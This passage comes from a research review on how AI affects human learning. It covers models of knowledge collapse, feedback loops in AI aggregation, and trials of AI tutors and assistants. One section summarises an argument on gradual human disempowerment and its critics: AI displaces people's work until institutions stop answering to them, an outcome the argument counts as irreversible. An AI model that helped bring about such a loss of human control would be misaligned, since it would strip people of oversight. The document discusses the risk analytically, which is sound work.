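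Better pooling of human knowledge is a more attractive proposal, because it raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy at which general knowledge survives. Public forums, professional networks and open repositories spread each discovery to more people, which also makes further learning more worthwhile. The returns diminish, since a very large community has to square its size for its general knowledge to survive about twice as much AI accuracy. But unlike a moratorium, pooling would do little harm if the model turned out to be wrong.

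### Would people really stop learning?

The risk of collapse depends mostly on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists measure with an elasticity. If the elasticity is 4, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). In the model, general knowledge can get trapped at zero only if the elasticity is above 4.

The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when very little knowledge is left. Halving a small stock of knowledge reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter, and the reward for learning to about 71% of what it was. With an elasticity of 4, people respond by cutting their effort to 0.71⁴, or about a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the smaller stock. With a higher elasticity, they do too little and the stock keeps shrinking. With a lower one, they do more than enough and the stock recovers, although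 more accurate AI still leaves the community with less general knowledge than before.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. Estimates of how working hours respond to pay are usually below 1, though people may find it easier to stop studying than to stop working. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity of learning, but they expect it to be lower where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times, to see how much their members' public contributions fall. This would be useful, but it would measure the response to better AI rather than to a lower reward for learning, so researchers couldn't compare the result directly with 4. On Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out. This drop is consistent with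 the model, but programmers may instead have been discussing the same problems somewhere less visible.

Like the other models in this section, this one shows that knowledge could collapse under certain assumptions. It does not show that a collapse is certain, although Kallel and El Louadi complain that people on social media have turned it into a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. None of the models measures whether knowledge is declining, or how fast.

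### Grandmothers and discovering machines

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one decision about effort, and that none of them are old, expert or mainly interested in teaching. She points to anthropological research on grandmothers, who keep working long after they can have children and pass on what they know. Senior doctors and engineers also pass on what they know. They aren't working for the reward that AI advice replaces, so they might keep producing general knowledge when younger people stop.

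Even a small contribution that doesn't depend on incentives would keep the stock of knowledge from settling at zero. In the simplified example with effort cut by half, experts who always add two points per period hold the stock at about 15, and experts who add three hold it at about 38. Both are far below 100, so Robbins's objection is a stronger argument against total collapse than against severe decline. It also depends on a continuing supply of experts, and if never-skilling affects today's young doctors, there will be no experienced ones to teach the generation after them.

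Another objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which has given biologists a great many predicted protein structures. They consider the assumption that AI adds nothing the weakest part of the model. That criticism applies only to the baseline version, because Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that makes discoveries. In that version, a low but positive level of knowledge replaces the zero-knowledge trap. More accurate personal advice still reduces the stock of knowledge, because people still cut their effort.

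But that calculation assumes the AI gives better advice without making more discoveries. The same technical progress would probably improve both, and the effect on general knowledge would then depend on which improves faster. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that machines can discover a lot where they can check their own results, as in games and formal proofs, but are more doubtful about open-ended questions. In a separate version of their model, AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, but general knowledge still vanishes when the advice is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough.

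If machines did produce enough knowledge, the shared stock could stay high while hardly anyone learned. This would be a success by the model's measure, which is how precise the community's knowledge is, not whether any person understands it. So the objection is a good answer to the fear that knowledge will collapse, but a weaker one to the fear that people will lose competence.

### Knowledge that narrows

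Knowledge collapse means something different in an earlier model. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) starts from the idea that language models tend to give answers near the centre of what people have written. If someone asks what causes inflation, for example, a chatbot might reply "monetary policy". This isn't false, but a person who hears nothing else may never learn about oil shocks or broken supply chains.

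In Peterson's model, the truth is a spread of possibilities, with common ones in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People decide whether investing in new knowledge is worth it to them, and those who invest also add to what the public knows. The public's picture comes from the 100 most recent contributions. When AI answers are cheap, people can end up exploring the tails less, and the public picture then drifts away from the truth.

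Repetition could make this worse. If opinions follow a bell curve and an AI system leaves out everything more than two standard deviations from the average, the remaining opinions have 88% of the original spread. If each new system learns only from the previous one's output and trims it in the same way, about half the spread is left after five rounds. People can interrupt this narrowing by looking for unusual knowledge themselves, but they will do so only if they still think it worthwhile.

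In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a community knows less and less about everything. In Peterson's model, a community may still have good answers to common questions, but it forgets the answers to rare ones, which could leave it unprepared for an unusual problem. Experiments can test whether AI is making people's ideas more alike.

### When AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a different problem in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. People ask an AI system what is true, its answers start to influence what they tell each other, and developers then train the system on what people say.

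They use a standard model of social learning in which each person starts with some evidence and repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people around them. Everyone eventually agrees, and the shared belief is accurate if everyone's evidence has had equal influence. But people mostly talk to others like themselves, which distorts the result. Suppose two-thirds of the population belongs to a majority group, and each person is ten times as likely to be in contact with a given member of their own group as with a given outsider. The majority should have 67% of the influence over the final belief, but in the model it gets 78% because its members reinforce one another.

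Now add an AI system that gives the majority exactly the right weight, 67%, in its training. Applying the paper's formula to this invented case gives the majority's final influence:

| How much people rely on the AI | Fast retraining | Slow retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 20% of the weight | 72% | 69% |
| The minority gives it 90%, the majority 5% | 85% | 76% |

When the AI retrains quickly, 90% of each new version comes from current beliefs, compared with 10% when it retrains slowly. The AI helps when everybody uses it moderately. But if the minority relies on it heavily and it retrains quickly, the minority repeats views that the majority has already influenced, the AI learns from the repetition, and the minority's own evidence nearly disappears. An AI that retrains slowly preserves more of what people believed before it influenced them.

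Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that retraining has a speed limit of this kind, above which almost no choice of training weights improves learning across all the levels of segregation and reliance they consider. This is a demanding standard, because reliance can range from almost none to almost total, and a fast system might still help in most real communities. They also find that heavy overrepresentation always does harm. If one group is twice as large as the other and both rely on the AI equally, the AI worsens learning whenever more than 80% of its training weight is on the larger group.

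Local systems do better than a single global one in the model. Suppose one group has first-hand information about health and the other about jobs. Separate systems for each topic both improve learning if each learns only from the informed group and that group relies on it more than the other does. Replacing them with a global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system gives a group the same weight on every topic. A large language model that relied on doctors for medicine and on employers for the job market would behave more like a set of local systems.

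People in this model also receive no new evidence after the start, so nobody can do an experiment that proves the consensus wrong. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that includes some correction. People in it can copy an AI system that itself follows the population's average. Copying takes little effort, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if everyone had learned alone. The population does better once people who copy a wrong answer can then learn for themselves, which requires them to have kept the ability to do so.

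### From lost competence to lost influence

A community could also lose control of its institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it could happen without any sudden AI takeover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, thinking and participation.
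2. AI replaces more and more of that work and thinking because it is cheaper or better.
3. Institutions then have less reason to respond to people, and people have less power to make them respond.
4. Changes in one area weaken people's influence in others. Companies that no longer need workers, for instance, can press governments to favour their interests.
5. The loss eventually becomes irreversible, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

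People could lose influence this way without becoming any less competent, since an employer may not care how skilled its former workers are. Losing competence makes the loss of influence worse, mainly by making it harder to reverse. If AI had done a tax office's analysis for thirty years, parliament could still vote to change the tax system, but no official could work out what the change would do or check the AI's forecast, so voters and ministers could not use their formal powers well.

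Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says feedback in their account only strengthens the trend, whereas he expects people who see what is happening to organise, resist and change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but it gives less reassurance that late resistance would work, because a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. People who want to resist would do better to start while institutions still depend on them.

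A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions the cultural part of the argument. It argues that AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but if people still have money, they will decide what succeeds. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. The post admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The argument works best for harms that some people suffer and others avoid. If almost everyone failed to acquire the same skill, there would be few flourishing people to copy, and the rest might not realise that anything was missing.

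Other critics think people could keep their economic power without working, by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them, and could rely on AI advisers to protect their interests. Defenders of the argument reply that shares might not give ordinary people a claim on all the new wealth, and that governments supporting people through taxes on AI might stop serving them. Good advisers would help with both problems, but people would have to be able to recognise bad ones, and a population that had stopped learning might depend on another AI to do so.

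## Classroom trials of AI tutors

In the models of knowledge collapse, AI advice gives people less reason to learn. AI tutors are supposed to do the opposite by leaving the work to the student. Researchers have tested several in ordinary schools and universities, with results ranging from clear gains to clear losses.

### Sierra Leone and Tennessee

Two of the largest trials reached very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that teaches mainly by asking questions. The researchers enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or over, in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned about half the classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students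 worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons.

An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The interval is wide because the researchers randomized 48 classrooms rather than 1,763 individual students. The Gemini group started with slightly lower scores, and without adjusting for this, the difference is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier scores is standard practice, so the unadjusted result isn't a serious objection.

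The results by grade are harder to explain. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students did 0.08 SD worse with Gemini than without it. The 16 grade 7 classrooms are too few to show that Gemini harms younger students, but the overall figure depends on the grade 8 students.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on the exercise site Khan Academy, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo available on the same page. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not give the answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot.

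The programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For a student who attended for the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD.

They also conclude that Khan Academy without AI would have produced similar gains. Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), a team that included Oreopoulos, had estimated in *Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World* that an hour of practice on the site produces a gain of about 0.005 SD on average, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The gain per hour in the Tennessee trial was 0.007 SD. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. But the AI seems unlikely to have contributed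 much, since students rarely messaged it. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

### Why the results differ

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
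|---|---|---|
| How students came to use the AI | Teachers built lessons around it | Students could ask it for help |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Remedial sessions, usually with other software |
| Duration | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years |
| Who ran the trial | The developer and its partners | Outside researchers |
| Average hours of use | 15 | 10.8 in the second year |
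| Effect | 0.258 SD | 0.084 SD in the second year |
| Effect per hour | 0.016 SD | 0.008 SD in the second year |

Some of the difference may be due to chance. If the true effects were equal, trials this precise would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Students in Sierra Leone also used Gemini for longer in one term than Tennessee students used Khan Academy in a year. This extra time explains some of the gap, but less than half, because each hour also had about twice the effect.

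The teacher's role is the most convincing explanation for the rest. Tennessee students had to decide to ask for help, whereas in Sierra Leone the lesson consisted of talking to the AI. Even there, attempts to get answers made up about a quarter of the conversation in the first week. This share had fallen to 1% by late November, based on an AI model's classification of the transcripts. In Tennessee, changing the software alone did not have this effect. After Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

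A teacher-led trial tests the whole lesson, not just the AI. Pair work, class discussion and the students' excitement about using tablets might have helped even without Gemini. One teacher described children rushing to class. Better teaching is a less likely explanation, because teachers in both groups had received the same training. Only a third group that used the same lesson plan without AI could have isolated Gemini's effect.

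The results also depend on the comparison group. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so Gemini was compared with weaker alternatives than Khanmigo was. Trials in other poor countries have also found large gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite one in Ghana, where two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 SD. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in which students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. English scores rose by 0.23 SD. The often-quoted figure of 0.31 SD comes from a broader test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison students had no after-school programme, so the trial measured the combined benefit of extra lessons and AI.

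Novelty probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Short trials can exaggerate benefits if students work hard only while a tool is new, but the estimated effect in Tennessee was larger in the second year than in the first. Google's involvement is a better reason for caution. The team registered its analysis in advance and gave the testing to an outside firm, which limits how far its interests could affect the scores. But the team still chose what to emphasise, and the summary of *Teaching with Gemini* leaves out the loss in grade 7.

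### What the AI adds

A cleaner test would give all students the same exercises and only some of them AI help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with more than 6,000 students in one Tennessee school district. All the students practised on the same maths platform, and the researchers randomly assigned who had AI help and who had to master an exercise before moving on.

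Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had both AI and the mastery rule, mainly on material they had practised. Even those gains were only marginally significant, so they could easily be due to chance. This is stronger evidence about AI than the two-year trial, but it covers only a brief period of practice and doesn't show what a year of such help would do.

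The most impressive result for an AI tutor comes from Harvard. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, gave physics undergraduates one lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Students learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, and the median student spent 49 minutes on it, versus 60 in class. This is one of the few trials to measure speed directly. But the students took the test straight after the lesson, and Harvard undergraduates can probably teach themselves better than most people can.

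*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports another university trial, which covered 2,379 students at a large public university in the United States. In a comparison of sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Students' activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated harm to grades was greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

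The fall in grades may exaggerate the loss of learning, because grades are not equivalent to scores on an unassisted test and some courses give marks for taking part. But the trial does show that a product called a tutor isn't necessarily safe for learning. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts what appears to be this trial with another by the same researcher, in which a little AI-supported maths practice seemed to help struggling middle school students. A tutor that sends students back to an exercise may affect learning very differently from one that lets them skip the reading.

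### Students who don't ask for help

A chatbot that waits for questions is hard for struggling students to use, because they have to notice that they are confused, work out what they don't understand and put it into words. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders came to a similar conclusion, calling their chatbot, Khanmigo, "a non-event" for most students. In 2026 Khan Academy redesigned it to join in throughout practice without waiting for students to ask.

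In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested another way for a tutor to take the initiative, during a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot, which tended not to give answers to anyone who hadn't made an effort. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems that became gradually harder. For the other half, an algorithm estimated what each student knew, partly from their conversations with the chatbot, and chose the difficulty of the next problem.

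The students whose problems the algorithm chose scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI, which the researchers attribute to greater engagement. The result covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or didn't meet other conditions. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Both groups had the chatbot, so the 0.15 SD is the benefit of choosing better problems, not of having an AI tutor. AI may therefore help more by choosing what a student attempts next than by answering questions about it.

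News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes a Cambridge experiment in which 149 students aged 16 to 18 tried unfamiliar maths problems with a human tutor, a version of Khanmigo or a search engine. The human-tutored group attempted the most questions. The AI group reported pushing themselves harder than the human-tutored group, but more of them felt stressed afterwards (19%, compared with 6% of those with a human tutor and 32% of those who searched the web). These results come from a single session and don't show which group learned most. They suggest that AI can keep teenagers working for 40 minutes. It is less clear whether the same teenagers would choose to return the next evening, and the records from Tennessee aren't encouraging.

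### Human tutors and the two-sigma claim

Hopes for AI tutors often go back to a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that the average student with a personal tutor did better than about 98% of students in a conventional class, a gain of two standard deviations, or "two sigma". Bloom challenged researchers to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well and cost less, and an AI tutor for every child looks like an obvious answer.

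Bloom's figure came mainly from experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught schoolchildren unfamiliar topics, such as probability, for about three weeks and then tested them on those topics. Narrow tests of newly taught material tend to produce much larger effects than broad tests of a subject. The tutored children, unlike the conventional class, also took regular quizzes, received corrections and had to reach a high score before moving on. A third group had quizzes and corrections in an ordinary class without personal tutors, and gained about one sigma, roughly half as much as the tutored children.

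Later trials of human tutoring programmes have found an average gain of about 0.3 SD, according to the research that Oreopoulos and Low review. That would take a median student to about the 62nd percentile, not the 98th as Bloom claimed. The gain is still among the largest from anything schools have tried, and about four or five times the average yearly gain in Tennessee, so an AI tutor that matched it would be very valuable.

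*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) compared AI and human tutors in a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools who used Eedi's maths website. Students who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

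Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after chatting with the supervised AI, 60.7% after chatting with a human tutor, and 56.2% after getting a written hint. The interval for the difference between supervised AI and human tutors runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the AI's advantage is likely but not certain. The comparison also relies on a single multiple-choice question on the same website, which is a limited test of transfer.

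The tutors approved 76% of the AI's messages with at most a tiny change, and a review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. The tutors most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. The trial shows that a human and an AI together can teach at least as well as a human alone, but not that the AI could do so unsupervised. If one tutor can supervise several chats at once, schools could give more students individual help for the same money.

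Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger follow-up with 1,525 students in ten schools. Over 12 weeks, the trial compares recorded lessons and practice questions, human tutors, and two versions of the AI, one of which receives information about the individual student. Human tutors still check every AI message. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registers a standardized maths test as the main outcome, which will be more informative than one question on the next topic. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them yet.

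Low cost is the strongest argument for AI tutors. Oreopoulos and Low put the Tennessee programme at about $15 per student per year and intensive human tutoring at several thousand dollars. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and produces a gain of 0.3 standard deviations (SD), each 0.1 SD costs $1,000. The Tennessee programme produces 0.06 SD for $15, or 0.1 SD for every $25. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the district was already paying for the rooms and staff, and most of the gain probably came from ordinary practice exercises. A school also can't match a human tutor's effect by giving a student five Khanmigo licences. But a district that can't afford human tutors has good reason to buy the cheap programme, whichever part of it produces the gain.

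### An average of 37 studies

Many smaller studies report much larger effects than the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in maths education, updated every two months. The November 2026 version combines the results of 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average benefit of 0.52 SD, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72.

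This estimate includes studies in which teachers used AI to prepare lessons, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI tutors alone. The effects also vary widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If they follow a bell curve, AI would reduce learning in about one study in nine.

The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem:

- The studies are small, with an average of about 160 participants.
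- In 17 of the 37, researchers did not assign students or classes at random. The 12 that randomized individual students found an average of 0.35 SD, although the evidence that study design affects the result is weak.
- Only three tested students after a delay, so the average mostly describes what students could do immediately after using AI.

Researchers are also more likely to publish studies that find a benefit. Strohmaier and colleagues found weak evidence against this bias in their maths studies, but they cite a broader analysis of science and technology subjects in which correcting for the bias left an effect of 0.08 SD. They have had to remove one study because it used another team's data without acknowledgement. Another meta-analysis, a well-known one on ChatGPT and learning, was retracted by its journal in April 2026 because of discrepancies. Given these problems, the large trials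 are a better guide to what a school can expect than the average of 0.52 SD.

The meta-analysis is more useful for comparing ways of using AI. The average effect was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 SD where it replaced the teacher. Only four studies tested replacement, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the results from Sierra Leone.

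*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a wider review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found less consistent benefits. It identifies 52 studies that could support conclusions about cause and effect, up from 20 in March 2026. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice problems than when they used it to complete their work, but neither use helped consistently. Only ten of the studies took place in American schools.

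### How much faster, and for whom

Researchers often convert these effects into months or years of schooling, which makes them sound like measurements of speed. *Teaching with Gemini* equates its 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. Chung and colleagues say their 0.15 SD may be worth six to nine months. Eedi reports that students who used its whole platform for two years gained 0.30 SD, which it counts as four months. The largest of the three effects gives the shortest time because each conversion assumes a different amount of normal progress in a year. Where students usually learn little at school, a modest gain can equal a year of normal progress. The *Teaching with Gemini* estimate therefore doesn't mean that students in Sierra Leone covered more than a year of the curriculum in eight weeks.

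Overall, students can learn noticeably more in the same lesson time with a well-run programme, but an AI tutor they are free to ignore adds little. None of the school trials found anything close to the tenfold increase in the speed of understanding assumed in the parliament example.

The benefits may also go mostly to the students who need them least. In Sierra Leone, the gain was 0.195 SD larger for each SD higher a student scored in maths at the start. On that pattern, a student who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a student one SD below average about 0.05 SD. The World Bank also found larger effects in Nigeria among students who were already doing well. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in gains between stronger and weaker students, but all the students in that trial were behind, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large differences.

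Unequal gains could matter beyond schools. In the earlier example of a task that needs ability three standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 0.25 SD for everyone meant that about 2,980 people in a million could do it. If gains grew with ability as steeply as they did in Sierra Leone, the number would be about 10,700. Many more people might then be able to develop a vaccine or misuse the same knowledge. This is not a forecast, because it extends a pattern in school maths far beyond the students in the trial. But it shows that an average gain can be a poor guide to gains among the most able people, who matter most for both the hopes and the fears about faster learning.

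Small yearly gains could also become large if they accumulated, but nobody has shown that they do. Ten years at 0.06 SD would add up to 0.6 SD, twice the average effect of human tutoring. At the start of the second year in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no remaining effect from the first year's programme, but the effect had been so small that they would probably have missed it even if it had lasted. Among the students they could follow across both years, those using the programme for the first time gained more than those in their second year. The students followed were few and unrepresentative, so this is only weak evidence that the benefits fade as students get used to the programme.

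Few studies of AI tutors last as long as two years. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a study of science revision in English schools, lasted four weeks. *Bridging the Gap*, a planned trial of Eedi with about 5,900 students, will last one school year and test, in particular, whether Eedi helps students from poorer families. No trial has followed children using an AI tutor from primary school to adulthood, so nobody knows whether they would become better at learning without one or come to need it.

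## Experiments that take the AI assistant away

Trials of AI tutors don't show how general assistants, which most students and workers use, affect learning. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without an assistant, then test everyone without one.

The AI group can score lower without having lost any skill. The other group has had more practice, so people who used AI could have improved a little and still be behind. These experiments are therefore mostly about failing to learn a skill (never-skilling) rather than losing one (deskilling).

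### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for maths practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but, instead of answers, gave hints that teachers had helped prepare. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's maths.

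According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with the ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. If the students without AI had averaged 50 marks in practice and 60 in the exam, those with GPT Base would have averaged 74 and about 50. Bastani and colleagues say students used the chatbot as a "crutch".

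GPT Tutor largely prevented the loss, so the harm depended on how the AI helped. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, but the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. Preventing the loss is also a modest achievement for a tutor, since students who work from a textbook avoid it too.

### Fractions, with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control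 group did all 15 problems without AI. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the score.

On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the control group.

This result has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed only people who had passed an attention check and solved at least 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could meet the second condition by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the analysis compared the stronger part of the control group with nearly all of the AI group. That could explain the whole gap. Without the AI's help, about a quarter of the people analysed in the AI group would probably have been excluded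 too. If they solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the group must have averaged about 75%, slightly more than the control group.

The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. The researchers excluded people who failed all three of its easy problems, which removed similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the control group a sidebar and took it away before the last three problems, in case the change of screen was distracting. This time the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD. The loss was still statistically significant, but in percentage points it was about a third as large as in the first experiment. People who had used AI skipped 10% of the problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

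The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Apart from the flawed first experiment, it comes mainly from the third, in which 168 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. People who had used AI got 76% of the final questions right and skipped 8%, while people who had worked without it got 89% right and skipped 1%. People may also give up much sooner on a reading question when nothing is at stake than on a task that matters to them, such as their tax return.

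### Asking for the answer

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification. Those who mainly got answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided, while those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This suggests that people can avoid the loss by asking for help of that kind, but Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to do so, and the self-selection that Fan warns about could explain the gap.

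The same experiment contains good evidence of self-selection. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, far more than the control group. They were probably better at fractions, or more interested in them, to begin with, since an assistant they didn't use can't have taught them. The three easy problems at the start had not revealed this difference. Similarly, some of the people who asked the AI for answers may have been weaker than the rest in ways the researchers couldn't see.

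Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among software developers. They asked 52 people who regularly program in Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect is plausibly anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they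 learned to find them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
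| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

All six people in the top and bottom rows let the AI write their code, but the two who then asked questions about it scored more than twice as high and took less than five minutes longer. If that held more widely, people could keep most of the convenience of AI and still learn. But two developers are too few to establish this, and they may have been more curious than the others. Cause and effect could also be reversed in the third row, since people who don't understand their code have more reason to keep asking the AI to fix it.

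### When people learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Some students could use ChatGPT or any other AI system, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. All of them then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

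The students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations (SD) higher on the immediate test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Their unaided essays in the second session were 0.24 SD better. About 30% of them never used the AI, so the gain for those who did may have been larger.

Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the assignment, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. More than half of them asked the AI to explain concepts. The tests covered facts and mechanisms, so students with AI spent more time on the tested material.

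The trial was small for effects of this size, so the figures are rough. According to an earlier draft, students who had been given AI broke the rules more often during the first test, which could have inflated their scores. Rule-breaking would not easily explain why they wrote better essays a week later, when an AI detector showed no difference between the groups.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students who worked with the AI and students who had it write for them. The second group handed in better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the results from Liu and colleagues and from Shen and Tamkin. Only about seven students had the AI write for them, though, and they too had chosen how to use it.

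People can also learn from a complete answer if it is a good example. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, despite spending less time and typing less. People who only read an AI-written letter did just as well as those who had practised with the tool. Learning therefore does not always come from effort. A beginner can learn how to write the next cover letter by reading a good one, but learns hardly anything about how to solve the next fraction problem from the answer "7/12".

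### Lawyers after the AI is gone

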